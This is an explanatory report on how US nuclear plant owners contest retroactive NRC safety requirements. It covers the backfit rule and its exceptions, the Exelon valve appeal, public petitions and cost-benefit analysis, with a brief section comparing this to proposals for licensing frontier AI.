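# How regulated firms contest mandated safety requirements with new evidence, and what this means for AI developers

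## What it means to contest a safety requirement

Firms need a regulator's permission for some dangerous activities, such as running a nuclear power station, drilling for oil at sea, selling a new medicine or flying passengers. To get it, they must satisfy the regulator that they can operate safely. The regulator may later learn of a hazard it had missed, or take a stricter view of one it knew about, and demand more from a firm it has already approved. This is called a retroactive requirement. Meeting it can be expensive, and firms often respond with their own studies, tests and calculations to show that the regulator has made a mistake.

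The success of such a reply depends on procedure as well as science. The US nuclear industry is a convenient example because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has written down most of the steps.

### What a licence settles

A licence allows one firm to do something the law otherwise forbids. In the US, private firms generally may not hold nuclear material without a licence, as the Supreme Court explained in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025). When a firm applies, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) holds a formal proceeding to decide whether the firm meets the legal criteria. The licence lasts a long time. The one in that case, for a private fuel store, lasts 40 years and can be renewed.

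The NRC keeps its powers over a plant after approving it. *Brief for the Federal Respondent in Opposition* (Prelogar, Kim and colleagues, 2021), a US government filing in a dispute over spent fuel, states that the Commission may amend, suspend or revoke a licence, inspect the plant and impose penalties. Over 40 years engineers learn things about floods, earthquakes and ageing steel that nobody knew at the start, so a later demand does not imply that the original licence was defective. *Backfitting Guidelines* (Allison, Conran and Trottier, 1990), the NRC's account of its own practice, calls such demands backfits and treats them as a normal part of regulation, provided the staff first review them formally.

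Corley Bend is a hypothetical nuclear plant on a river bank. The NRC licensed it with a six-metre flood wall. Years later, a new study puts the worst likely flood at seven metres, and the NRC wants an eight-metre wall.

### Rules, orders and changed readings

The demand could come as a rule for all river plants, an order to Corley Bend's owner alone, or a new interpretation of a decades-old rule. The form determines whom the owner argues with and when.

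If the NRC writes a rule, the owner can comment on the draft like anyone else and can challenge the final version in a federal court of appeals within 60 days. In court, it has to argue about river plants in general. Corley Bend's unusual site may justify exempting that plant, but it is a poor reason to strike down the rule for everyone.

An order is directed at a particular owner. Under the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, the NRC must state the violations, hazardous conditions or other facts behind the order. The owner normally has 20 days to answer under oath, admitting or denying each allegation, and may demand a hearing. If public health or safety requires it, the NRC can make the order effective immediately and hold the hearing afterwards. If the order is a backfit, the NRC must also follow its backfit rule, which governs when it has to justify the cost. An owner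 who consents to the order gives up the hearing and any later appeal to a court.

A change in how NRC staff interpret a regulation is harder to see. Suppose the regulation demands protection against "the worst flood reasonably to be expected", and for 30 years the staff accepted the river's historical record as the measure of this. Inspectors now take the phrase to include the failure of a dam upstream, so the flood wall is too low even though the regulation's wording is the same. Allison and colleagues count this as a backfit too, because the definition covers a staff position that is new or different from the one that applied before. The staff may sincerely believe they are applying the rule as it always stood. The NRC's procedure therefore let a firm claim that a demand was a backfit when the staff had not treated it as one, and appeal if the staff rejected the claim.

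Some regulatory pressure takes none of these forms. The NRC's backfit rule does not cover optional requests, but in 1989 and 1990 surveys, licensees complained that the NRC treated optional actions as if they were requirements.

### Four ways to respond

Once the demand arrives, the owner of Corley Bend has four responses, and it can combine them:

- It can dispute the requirement itself, by arguing that the river will never reach seven metres. If it wins, the wall stays at six.
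- It can ask for an exemption. Here it accepts that eight-metre walls make sense for river plants generally, but points out that its own pumps and generators stand on a bluff well above any flood. The rule continues to bind everyone else.
- It can propose an equivalent measure, such as watertight doors and a second set of pumps on the roof. The owner accepts the aim, which is to keep the cooling system running in a flood, and offers another way to achieve it.
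- It can go to court and argue that the regulator exceeded its powers, skipped a required step or ignored the evidence.

The evidence a firm needs depends on how it contests the requirement. An owner ordered to build a flood wall needs hydrological evidence to dispute the predicted flood, or engineering tests to support using watertight doors instead. Going to court is usually the last step, and judges will not redesign the wall. If the owner wins, the regulator may only have to decide again and give better reasons.

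### The terms that decide a dispute

New evidence means facts or test results that the regulator did not have when it imposed the requirement. At Corley Bend, the owner might drill sediment cores from the river bank and find no trace of a flood above five and a half metres in the past 2,000 years. A new argument about the old flood study would not count as new evidence.

The burden of proof is the duty to establish a point, and the side that bears it loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose the cores are patchy and the experts split evenly. The owner must build the higher wall if it has the burden of proving the wall unnecessary, but not if the regulator has to prove it necessary. The burden can also be divided. An owner who challenges the immediate effect of an NRC order must first produce some evidence that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". The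 NRC staff must then persuade the presiding officer that adequate evidence supports the order.

The standard of review is how wrong a decision must be before an appeal body or court will overturn it. Judges who looked at the matter afresh would decide for themselves whether the river can reach seven metres. On technical questions, however, judges commonly defer to the regulator and ask only whether a reasonable regulator could have thought so, which means the owner can lose even with the better evidence.

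A stay suspends the requirement while the challenge is decided. If there is no stay, the owner has to build the wall in the meantime, and winning two years later does the owner little good. But a stay would let the reactor operate for those two years behind a wall that may be too low. The NRC has chosen caution for orders with immediate effect. The presiding officer may not grant a stay, and even a ruling for the firm has no effect until the Commission itself acts on it.

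Parts of this procedure may soon change, because the NRC proposed in March 2026 to streamline contested hearings. Independent judges would still preside, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC looks to streamline hearing timelines under new rule* (2026), and the agency estimated that the change would save it and the participants $51.7 million over five years. The final rule was due on 20 October 2026, according to the September edition of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

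### Whether firms should have a right to contest

The simplest reason to let firms contest requirements is that regulators make mistakes. The owner of Corley Bend knows its site better than anyone in Washington, and building a useless wall would leave it less money to replace a worn pump. Investors also need some idea of what a plant will cost over its life. Allison and colleagues gave "order, discipline, and predictability" as aims of the NRC's process, along with better use of the staff's time and the firms' money. A regulator that expects a challenge also has to write down its reasons. Even where the NRC may disregard cost, its staff must document the purpose of a backfit and the grounds for imposing it, and both the plant's owner and its neighbours can read that record.

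Critics can object to delay, but mostly when a requirement is stayed, because the hazard then remains while the parties argue. A regulator that can issue immediately effective orders can enforce the requirement first and hear objections afterwards.

Regulatory staff who know that firms will bring in lawyers and consultants to contest every demand may ask for less, or not ask at all. How often this happens is hard to tell, because requirements that nobody proposed leave no record. Firms can also feel pressure not to contest. In the NRC's surveys, firms worried that filing a backfit claim or an appeal would make them look unresponsive, and by 1990 the agency had proposed changing its performance assessments to penalize firms less for appealing.

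Another objection is that outdated designs survive. The NRC's backfit protection starts at the construction permit or, for reactors whose permits date from before May 1985, six months before the agency docketed the application for an operating licence. The agency must justify any stricter requirement after that date, so an old plant can keep features that the agency would refuse in a new one. This objection is harder to meet than the complaint about delay, because the protection that lets outdated designs survive also gives investors the predictability they want. Abolishing hearings would not remove this conflict. How much of the old design survives depends mainly on how much justification the regulator must produce and on who bears the burden of proof.

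### What the public can do

Suppose the NRC is content with six metres, but a resident downstream wants eight. Her position is much weaker than the owner's, because the owner can insist on a hearing about an order the NRC has issued to it, while she has to persuade the NRC to issue an order.

The usual route is a petition to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) under 10 CFR 2.206. Anyone may ask the agency to modify, suspend or revoke a licence, without showing a personal stake. The director of the responsible NRC office then either opens a proceeding or refuses in writing with reasons. The petitioner cannot appeal a refusal to the Commission, but the commissioners may review it on their own initiative within 25 days, unless the agency extends the time. They may consider only whether the refusal was an abuse of the director's discretion.

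Full success is rare. The best overall count is in *Commission Briefing 10 CFR 2.206 Process* (Ginsberg, 2018). Ginsberg is an interested party, having acted as counsel for the Nuclear Energy Institute, the nuclear industry's trade association.

| Outcome of petitions since 1975 | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Granted at least in part | 95 | 23% |
| Denied, but NRC staff took some action on the subject | 51 | 12% |
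| Denied | 266 | 65% |
| Total | 412 | 100% |

Ginsberg added the top two rows and credited petitions with new staff action in 35% of cases. That figure is probably too high. In May 2012 an NRC Licensing Board, a panel of the agency's judges, had asked the staff for every petition that won the substantive relief it sought. The staff returned 142 decisions out of 387, including some where they had acted before the decision. The Board rejected the list in its *Memorandum and Order* because the action in many cases, if not most, was "patently not substantive". Only two of the 387 petitions had fully succeeded. The relief in one of them, a 1990 case about antitrust conditions at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, was a report that the operator had to file.

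More recent figures show the same pattern. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's 10 CFR 2.206 Petition Review Process* (2017) covered 38 petitions from fiscal years 2013 to 2016 and found that none had led to an order. Staff told the auditors that the criteria for rejecting petitions were open to interpretation, and some petitioners objected that the people reviewing a petition had made the decision it challenged. Ginsberg answered that orders are the most extreme remedy, so their absence is a poor measure, and that petitions often raise problems the staff are already handling. These points have some merit, but they do not help a petitioner who thinks the staff are handling the problem badly.

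Courts offer little relief. The group Public Watchdogs asked the NRC to suspend the decommissioning of the San Onofre plant in California, where the operators were moving spent fuel from pools into dry canisters. It also asked the federal appeals court to halt the work until the NRC answered. The court declined, saying the agency needed more time, and the NRC later denied the petition. The operators finished moving the fuel in August 2020. In January 2021 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit (2021) dismissed the group's challenge to the denial in a ruling that set no precedent.

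The court in *Public Watchdogs v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* followed *Heckler v. Chaney*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision, according to the opinion's text on FindLaw. Courts presume that they may not review an agency's refusal to enforce. A challenger can overcome this presumption by showing that the agency has adopted a policy so extreme that it abandons its legal duty, or that a law supplies a meaningful standard for judging the refusal. Public Watchdogs could show neither. An earlier appeals court had also held such a refusal unreviewable because there was no standard for judging it, according to the case digest Syfert.

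Members of the public can also petition for a new rule or seek to join a licensing case as a party. In 2015, outsiders could apply to join the NRC's review of the San Onofre licence changes, but nobody did. Applicants have to show a genuine dispute on a material issue, and those who are not admitted as parties cannot challenge the licence in court. In 2025, the Supreme Court applied this rule to Texas, holding that the state's comments on a fuel store planned for its territory did not make it a party.

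These figures show that a firm resisting a requirement starts with rights that a citizen seeking one lacks, but they don't measure how often firms win.

### Licensing proposals for AI

Proposals to license AI in a similar way date from the early 2020s, and the idea came up at a US Senate hearing in May 2023. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) discusses requiring a government licence for the wide release of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and possibly for their development too. The paper compares this with licensing in aviation, power generation, medicines and banking. It considers licensing justified only for the highest risks and possibly excessive for the models of 2023, and warns that premature rules could become hard to change and that regulators without enough expertise could fall under the industry's influence.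 It also calls for developers to repeat risk assessments and update safeguards when important facts emerge after release, which is close to what nuclear regulators call a backfit. The law in force in October 2026 covers only part of this. The EU AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models but does not require a licence of this kind, the main US federal proposals are still bills, and the US government acted against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026 through an order aimed at that model.

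## Establishing whether the regulator must justify the cost

The owner of Corley Bend thinks an eight-metre flood wall would be a waste of money. Before it pays consultants to prove this, it should find out whether the NRC is allowed to consider the cost. US nuclear law requires this for some safety changes and forbids it for others. A firm that misjudges which rule applies can spend a year on an argument that the agency is not allowed to accept.

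Whether the NRC must justify the cost depends on section 50.109 of its regulations, the backfit rule, which applies mainly to nuclear power reactors. eCFR's *Backfitting* has the current wording, which the NRC last amended in July 2024.

### What counts as a backfit

The owner starts by showing that the demand is a backfit at all. Three things have to be true:

- The demand changes the plant. This covers equipment and design, and also the procedures and organisation needed to run the place, so an order to hold flood drills can be a backfit just as an order to pour concrete can.
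- The demand results from a new or amended regulation, or from a staff interpretation that differs from the one that applied before.
- The demand comes after the plant's cut-off date. The line between older and newer construction permits, which Allison and colleagues put at 1 May 1985, is 21 October 1985 in the current text.

Whether an interpretation is new depends on what the old one was. Allison and colleagues say to look first at regulations, orders and the plant's licence, and then at the firm's own written promises, such as those in its safety analysis report or in letters to the NRC. Staff interpretations also count if the staff wrote them down explicitly in a regulatory guide, a bulletin or the Standard Review Plan, the manual that reviewers follow. An inspector's remark on a site visit would not be enough.

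Some demands fall outside the rule. The NRC can change how many copies of a safety report it wants without justifying the change. It can also ask Corley Bend to recalculate its worst flood, because a request for information changes nothing at the plant, but it must usually show that the safety question is important enough to justify the work. If Congress wrote the eight-metre wall into a statute, the owner could not contest it under the rule.

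Firms also lose some of this protection when they ask the NRC to approve a change. Suppose Corley Bend's owner applies to run the reactor at higher power, and the NRC agrees on condition that the owner raises the wall. The NRC calls this a forward fit. Its current policy on forward fits dates from September 2019, and Benowitz, Klett and Reed (2020) explain the policy in a draft revision of the 1990 guidelines. NRC staff must justify a forward fit and the firm can appeal, but the backfit rule does not apply.

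### The two findings

If the demand is a backfit and no exception applies, the NRC may impose it only if it finds that the change would substantially increase the overall protection of public health and safety, or of national security. The NRC must also find that this increase justifies the direct and indirect costs at that plant.

A proposal can fail on either point. A $500 warning sign that made flooding slightly less harmful might well be worth $500, but the improvement would be too small to count as substantial. A second cooling building might make the plant much safer but cost more than the added safety was worth.

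The agency has to make the findings, so it carries the burden of proof. If the flood study is too uncertain to support those findings, the wall stays at six metres.

The price of concrete is only one of the things the NRC considers. Its analysis may also cover:

- the money the plant loses while it is shut for the work;
- the radiation that employees would receive;
- whether extra equipment would make the plant harder to run safely;
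- the NRC's own staff time;
- whether the plant's age or design makes the change impractical.

Timing also matters because the owner may have other safety projects under way. The Executive Director for Operations, who heads the NRC's staff, or a designee approves each analysis. The agency is not allowed to delay the plant's other licensing business because the analysis is unfinished.

### When cost drops out

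The NRC can skip both findings if it relies on one of the exceptions. The table sets out the grounds it can use.

| Ground for the backfit | What the NRC has to establish | Can the owner argue that the change costs too much? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost-justified improvement | A substantial increase in protection that justifies the plant's costs | Yes |
| Compliance | The plant falls short of its licence, an NRC rule or order, or its own written commitment | No |
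| Adequate protection | The plant needs the change to be adequately safe, or the NRC is redefining what "adequate" means | No |

The owner therefore starts by asking which ground the NRC is using. The NRC should give that ground in its written reasons, though in an emergency it can act first and write them afterwards.

Even under an exception, cost can affect how the owner meets the requirement. If two methods would both reach the required level of safety, the owner can ordinarily choose between them. If the NRC needs to prescribe a particular method, it may consider cost when choosing among those that work. So even if the owner of Corley Bend loses the argument about whether to protect against a seven-metre flood, it might still save money if a less expensive method would work.

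### Adequate protection

US nuclear law requires a minimum level of safety, called adequate protection, regardless of cost. In 1985, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made this requirement less clear when it rewrote the 1970 backfit rule, which governs required changes to existing plants. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, challenged the new version in court.

In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the whole rule. According to a later history by NRC staff, the reason was that the agency could have read the text as permission to consider cost when it defined or redefined adequate protection. The NRC issued a new version in 1988, changing only what was necessary to meet the court's concerns. Opponents challenged that version too, and the same court upheld it in 1989.

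Corley Bend shows why the point was worth litigating. Suppose that adequate protection there requires a seven-metre wall, and the owner proves that the wall would cost more than the plant will ever earn. If cost could affect the minimum, the NRC might decide that six metres was adequate after all. A plant with poor finances would then have a lower safety standard than a profitable one. Under the two rulings, the owner must build to seven metres or stop operating. Cost matters only for protection above the minimum, such as an eighth metre.

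This makes it important where the minimum lies, but section 50.109 doesn't define it numerically. An agency that wanted to avoid a cost analysis could be tempted to call a useful improvement essential. However, once the NRC decides that a plant needs a change for adequate protection, it must always require that change under the rule. It cannot later exempt a plant because the work turned out to be expensive.

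### Compliance

The compliance exception looks less controversial, because an owner whose plant is breaking an existing rule has a weak case for demanding a cost study before complying.

Staff could treat almost any change of mind as a compliance problem by deciding that the rule always meant what they now think it means. The Commission addressed this in 1985 by explaining that the compliance exception was for firms that failed to meet "known and established standards" because of an "omission or mistake of fact". New or modified interpretations of compliance fell outside the exception and needed a full backfit analysis. This passage is central to Exelon's *Appeal of Imposition of Backfit Regarding Compliance with 10 CFR § 50.34(b)* (2016), in which the power company contested a demand about safety valves.

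The dam upstream of Corley Bend can illustrate the distinction. If the owner's engineers had told the NRC in 1984 that the dam held back 20 metres of water when the true figure was 40, the NRC would have approved the flood wall because of a mistake of fact, and the exception would apply. If the staff had instead known the true figure, discussed it with the owner, and decided that a dam failure was too unlikely to guard against, a later inspector who disagreed would have a new interpretation. To require a higher wall, the NRC would then have to show that adequate protection requires it or that the safety gain justifies the cost.

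The physical danger is the same in both versions of the story. What differs is what the staff knew when they said yes.

### Appealing inside the NRC

A firm can appeal within the NRC if it thinks a backfit does not qualify for the exception the staff have used. Allison and colleagues explain that a firm can also appeal when the NRC justifies a backfit as a cost-justified improvement, and ask the agency to change or withdraw the demand.

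A firm appeals first to the director of the responsible NRC office. If the director refuses the appeal, the firm can take it to the Executive Director for Operations. In Exelon's case, a panel of NRC employees who had not been involved in the original dispute advised each official.

Section 50.109 makes the NRC's Executive Director responsible for carrying out the backfit rule, so the final internal decision belongs to the head of the staff whose work the firm is challenging, not to an independent court. A committee of senior NRC managers reviews demands aimed at many plants at once. In the presentation *Facility-Specific & Compliance Backfits*, Reddick (2016), one of Exelon's lawyers, pointed out that this committee had no part in an appeal about a single plant unless it served as the panel. Reddick also wanted the firm and the staff to have an equal chance to present their case to the panel.

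### The valves at Byron and Braidwood

Byron and Braidwood are nuclear stations in Illinois with two reactors each. High pressure keeps the water that cools each reactor's core from boiling. A tank called the pressurizer, which normally holds both water and steam, controls the pressure. If the pressure rises too high, safety valves open, let out steam and close again.

The dispute was about what would happen if the emergency cooling pumps started by mistake. They would force extra water into the system until the pressurizer was full, and valves meant for steam would have to let out water. If the valves then closed, the reactor would shut down and could later restart, but if one stuck open, the reactor would lose cooling water through it, much as through a small broken pipe.

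Exelon's safety reports for the plants classed the mistaken pump start as a fault of moderate frequency and committed the plants to preventing faults in this class from developing into more serious ones. Meeting that commitment depended on the valves closing after passing water.

NRC staff had already considered this in two safety evaluations. According to the NRC's list of documents in the case, they completed the first, for a power increase, on 4 May 2001 and the second, for a change to the valve settings, on 26 August 2004. The main evidence was a set of tests by the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. While reviewing a further power increase in 2011, the staff reconsidered the question and decided that the valves' ability to handle water was "unsubstantiated".

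On 9 October 2015 the staff told Exelon that the plants did not comply with their licensing basis or with three of the NRC's general design criteria, which are broad safety requirements for reactors. The staff acknowledged that this was a change of position and therefore a backfit. But they relied on the compliance exception, so they did not analyse whether fixing the problem was worth the cost.

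Exelon appealed on 8 December to William Dean, the director of the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation. It argued that the staff had not identified any omission or mistake of fact and had simply changed their minds about what compliance required. It put its case to Dean's panel at a public meeting the following March.

Dean rejected the appeal on 3 May 2016. He concluded that the earlier reviewers had mistakenly thought the valves were qualified for water. Those reviewers seemed to have known something about the industry tests, but he thought this did not help Exelon, because the NRC already required properly qualified valves at the time.

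On 2 June Exelon appealed again, to Victor McCree, the Executive Director for Operations. It accepted that the ban on faults growing more serious was long established, but objected that the ban did not specify how to prove that a valve would close. The documents in which the NRC asked for valves qualified for water dated from December 2005 and 2007, after both approvals, and were guidance with no legal force. The staff also wanted documents under the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) code. Exelon replied that the relevant part of the code covered protection against excess pressure, which was not the valves' function in this event.

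Exelon also complained that Dean had quoted the Commission's 1985 sentence about omissions and mistakes of fact but left out the next sentence, which excludes new interpretations. Exelon was an interested party, but its case rested mainly on the omitted sentence.

### What the second panel found

McCree appointed a new panel and asked it five questions, beginning with whether the old approvals were based on a mistake. The panel's reasoning is recorded in a draft report that still contains its editors' corrections and comments, so the exact wording may have changed later.

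The panel concluded that the staff had not misunderstood the valves in 2001 or 2004. It found no sign that Exelon had claimed the valves were ASME-certified for water, or that the staff had believed they were. The 2001 reviewers knew that the evidence consisted of tests on valves of the same type. They had asked the agency's mechanical engineers for help, and the NRC's most knowledgeable specialist on these valves considered the tests and judged that the valves would probably close.

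A margin comment in the draft complicates this a little. Someone on the panel wanted to add a discussion of a "new idea", that the 2001 reviewer thought an earlier approval already covered water discharge in this event. If that was right, there may have been a mistake after all. The draft still concludes that the staff made an informed technical judgement.

The panel then looked for the "known and established" standard that the plants had allegedly failed to meet. It agreed with the staff that the ban on escalating faults was such a standard, but found none that required the staff to assume that a valve without ASME certification for water would stick. The demand for certification first appeared in the Exelon backfit.

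The staff also argued that Exelon should have assumed a valve failure under the single-failure rule, which requires designers to show that a plant can cope when one important component fails. The panel traced the idea of applying this rule to the valves back to a draft notice from 2015. As late as August 2005, a footnote in the NRC's regulations described the agency's position on a related class of failures as "under development". The standard is also hard to call established because the NRC did not apply it consistently. After its December 2005 guidance came out, the agency accepted the same industry tests for another plant, Beaver Valley.

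The panel therefore described the 2015 demand as a new or modified interpretation, which fell outside the compliance exception. It still thought operators should avoid passing water through the valves where they could, by using training, emergency procedures and other relief valves.

One of McCree's questions was how much the plants' existing arrangements added to their overall risk, and the panel asked the NRC's research office to help answer it. Even a fix that always stopped the pressurizer from overfilling would reduce the chance of core damage by at most about 1.5 in ten million per year. The estimate assumed that every overfilling would lead to a small loss of coolant, so the true benefit was probably lower. The panel called the contribution to overall risk very small, but noted that engineers also value several layers of defence, which a single risk figure does not fully reflect.

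McCree granted the appeal on 15 September 2016, just over eleven months after the staff imposed the backfit. The second review included a 61-page final report by the panel and a 48-page risk study, according to the contents list of the NRC's *Response to Exelon Appeal of Backfit Imposed on Braidwood and Byron Stations* (2016).

### Why the old record decided the appeal

Exelon won its appeal without having to settle the engineering question. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis, McCree repeatedly acknowledged the technical issues but based his decision on whether the staff had met the conditions for the exception. The law firm advised other companies that the technical issue may matter less than applying those conditions rigorously.

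The useful evidence of what NRC reviewers believed in 2001 was already in the files: their questions, the company's answers, and the safety evaluation in which the staff explained their decision. New valve tests would have been of limited use, because a successful test in 2016 would have suggested that the valves worked but could not have shown what the reviewers had believed. Even the research office's risk estimate was only background, though it would have mattered much more if the NRC had tried to justify the cost.

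For the owner of Corley Bend, this means looking for the 1984 flood review before drilling any sediment cores. If the old correspondence shows that NRC staff knew about the dam and accepted the risk, the owner can stop the NRC from relying on the compliance exception. If it shows that the owner gave them the wrong figures, new cores will not help the owner's argument about cost, though they may still help show that the flood is impossible.

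A firm has good reason to rely on a decision that the regulator made knowingly, though the result can seem perverse. If a careful reviewer makes a bad judgement and records it, the firm has a strong defence, but if a careless one overlooks the issue, the NRC is free to demand a fix whatever it costs. The NRC could also have pursued Exelon on the other grounds. The panel left that choice to Dean's office, although the office would have struggled to show a substantial increase in protection because the estimated benefit was so small.

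The appeal is only one case, so it does not show how often firms win. It involved unusually well-documented reviews and a company that could afford two rounds. An owner with sparse records would be in a weaker position even if its valves were better.

### New facts and old mistakes

The Exelon case did not settle the harder question of whether the regulator must justify the cost when the old reviewers made no error with the information they had, but scientists later discover something new.

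According to Reddick, NRC staff had thought in a separate dispute about faults in plants' electricity supplies that an "omitted fact" could include information that did not exist when they approved the plant, or that nobody could reasonably have known. Reddick argued that this would make every approval provisional, because a regulator could always find something its predecessors had not known and then use the compliance exception to avoid a cost analysis.

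Reddick has the better argument. A person can normally omit a fact only if they had some chance to include it. The staff's definition would also have covered the new flood study at Corley Bend, even though discoveries of that kind are the usual reason for a backfit. If every discovery counted as an omission, the NRC would rarely have to justify costs. Under the narrower reading, the NRC can still protect the public by acting without regard to cost if a discovery shows that the plant is not adequately safe.

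Some of Reddick's other proposals would have helped firms more than the rule seems to require. She wanted a "known and established standard" to be specific, legally binding and in force for that plant at the time of the approval. The timing condition is reasonable, but requiring specificity is more doubtful because many safety rules are broad on purpose. A plant can plainly violate a broad rule, for example by having no working flood protection, and it would be odd if the NRC then had to prove that repairs were worth the money.

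The 2020 draft guidelines put the staff's decisions in a fixed order. Staff first check whether the backfit rule covers the action and the firm, and whether the action is a backfit. They then consider the adequate protection exception, followed by the compliance exception. They ask whether the change is a cost-justified, substantial improvement only if neither exception applies, so much of a backfit dispute can take place before cost is discussed.

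### What changed in 2025 and 2026

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. One of its instructions dealt with backfits without using the term, requiring the NRC to set "stringent thresholds" for demanding changes to a reactor's design once construction was under way.

The NRC responded on 1 July 2026 with a proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. The rule would amend Parts 52 and 53 of the regulations to change when the NRC can order design changes for plants that use a design it has certified or a reactor made under a manufacturing licence. According to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the agency would no longer be able to order a change to a certified design on the ground that the change would make plants more alike.

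The NRC's summary of the main provisions does not list an amendment to section 50.109. The proposal would still affect some backfit disputes, because section 50.109 refers arguments about certified designs to Part 52. An older plant such as Corley Bend would see little difference on this point.

A less prominent part of the proposal, which could matter more to existing plants, would let firms depart from the general design criteria without a formal exemption. The NRC staff accused Exelon of failing to meet three of these criteria. If firms can lawfully follow alternatives, the NRC may find it harder to base a compliance backfit on a general criterion alone.

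A companion proposal would remove the duty to keep radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable". According to POWER, NRC officials considered this standard open-ended and subjective and want to rely more on numerical limits. Inspectors have less room to reinterpret a number than "reasonably achievable", so this change could also reduce disputes over changed interpretations of the rules.

None of this was law when the comment period for the main proposal closed on 31 August 2026, the deadline given in Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's September timetable listed 17 February 2027 for the final radiation rule and 26 February for the final version of the main proposal.

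In January 2026 the NRC's *Commercial Non-Power Production or Utilization Facilities* (2026) extended the backfit rule to commercial nuclear facilities that do not generate power, but not to non-commercial ones such as research reactors. The 2020 draft guidelines had treated both as outside the rule. The NRC reinterpreted its existing regulations without amending them, and in this case the new reading gave firms more protection.

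ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* describes a rule that lets applicants reuse evidence from federal demonstration projects. The rule is the first major change to reactor regulations under the executive order. Applicants still have to meet the NRC's requirements, and the rule does not change when the agency must justify a backfit.

The NRC also published its final rule on contested hearings on 3 November 2026, two weeks later than planned. The new procedures apply to proceedings it announces from 3 December. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains that the rule creates three tracks for licensing disputes, with strict deadlines for decisions. The tracks do not cover enforcement cases. The rule also removes the staff's hearing file and lets participants withhold nonpublic drafts and some internal communications, documents that could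 help a firm reconstruct what reviewers knew when they approved a plant.

People's memories may become a less reliable substitute for written records. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the NRC had been losing its "very senior, most experienced folks", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule*. The second Exelon panel was able to discuss the case with people involved in the original review, but a panel that can't do this has to rely on what the reviewers wrote down.

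For now, the basic rule that Exelon used still applies. The NRC must show a substantial safety gain that justifies the plant's costs, unless it can show that the demand falls under the compliance or adequate-protection exceptions.

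## Showing that the safety gain is too small for the cost

Suppose the owner of Corley Bend has persuaded the NRC that it should consider cost. Both sides agree that a seven-metre wall gives adequate protection, but the NRC wants an eighth metre, which would cost $3 million, as a cost-justified improvement. The owner wants to show that the safety gain is too small to justify the expense, and most of the argument will be about four numbers.

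### The calculation

The NRC estimates how much harm a change would avert and converts the answer into dollars:

averted harm = reduction in accident frequency × consequence of one accident × remaining years × value per unit of harm

For radiation, the unit of harm is the person-rem. A rem measures the dose to one person, and the person-rem total is the sum of those doses across a population. The total is 1,000 person-rem whether 1,000 people each receive one rem or 100,000 people each receive a hundredth of a rem.

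The NRC (2022) values each person-rem averted at $5,200. It starts from a "value of a statistical life" of $9 million, which is what society would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. For example, if 100,000 people would each pay $90 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $9 million. The NRC multiplies the $9 million by the Environmental Protection Agency's estimate of fatal cancer risk, 5.8 in 10,000 per person-rem, and rounds the result.

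The previous value was $2,000. The NRC (1995) adopted it for health effects only, so property damage has to be counted separately. The new value is in 2014 dollars, so an owner comparing it with this year's construction prices should adjust for inflation.

Suppose that a flood of between seven and eight metres hits Corley Bend once in 100,000 years on average, and that one such flood in ten would knock out the cooling system and cause a large release. The eighth metre would then cut the frequency of a release by 1 in a million a year. A release would cause a collective radiation dose of 5 million person-rem, and the plant has 20 years left to run.

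- Harm averted: 0.000001 × 5,000,000 × 20 = 100 person-rem
- Value: 100 × $5,200 = $520,000

The wall costs nearly six times the dollar value of the harm it would avert, so it fails the cost-benefit test. By the NRC's cancer estimate, 100 person-rem amounts to 0.058 expected deaths, so the owner would spend about $52 million for each death avoided.

The owner gains little by arguing about the value of a person-rem. The NRC recommends testing results with values from $2,600 to $7,800, and even the highest gives a benefit of only $780,000. The estimate of how often these floods occur matters far more. If new evidence shows that they are ten times as common as estimated, the benefit rises to $5.2 million, which is enough to justify the wall. An owner who pays for a better flood study may therefore produce evidence that supports the NRC's requirement.

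### Discounting and remaining life

The owner pays for the wall now, but the benefit is spread over 20 years. NRC staff therefore discount the benefit, counting future harm averted as worth less than harm averted today. In the formula, they replace the number of remaining years, T, with (1 − e^(−rT))/r, where r is the yearly discount rate. Twenty years then count as about 15 at a 3 percent rate and just under 11 at 7 percent.

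| Benefit of the eighth metre | Undiscounted | At 3 percent | At 7 percent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original flood estimate, 20 years left | $520,000 | $391,000 | $280,000 |
| Floods ten times as common, 20 years left | $5.2 million | $3.9 million | $2.8 million |
| Floods ten times as common, 10 years left | $2.6 million | $2.2 million | $1.9 million |

With the new flood evidence and 20 years left on the licence, the $3 million wall passes the cost-benefit test at a 3 percent discount rate and fails at 7 percent. With ten years left, it fails at any discount rate. An owner close to the end of its licence therefore has a good argument against expensive building work, unless it plans to seek renewal. Renewal helps the NRC's case, but doubling the years of operation does not double the benefit, because benefits in later years are discounted more heavily. On the original flood estimate,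 40 years of operation instead of 20 raises the benefit at 3 percent from $391,000 to about $606,000.

### Counting only the extra safety

The reduction in frequency has to be measured from the protection the plant already has or would have anyway. A firm appealing a cost-justified backfit will often do best by disputing this marginal benefit.

Suppose Corley Bend's owner fitted watertight doors last year that would keep water away from the pumps in nine out of ten of these floods. The eighth metre of wall would hold back as much water as before, but it would prevent only a tenth as many releases because the doors would already prevent the rest. Its undiscounted benefit would fall from $520,000 to $52,000.

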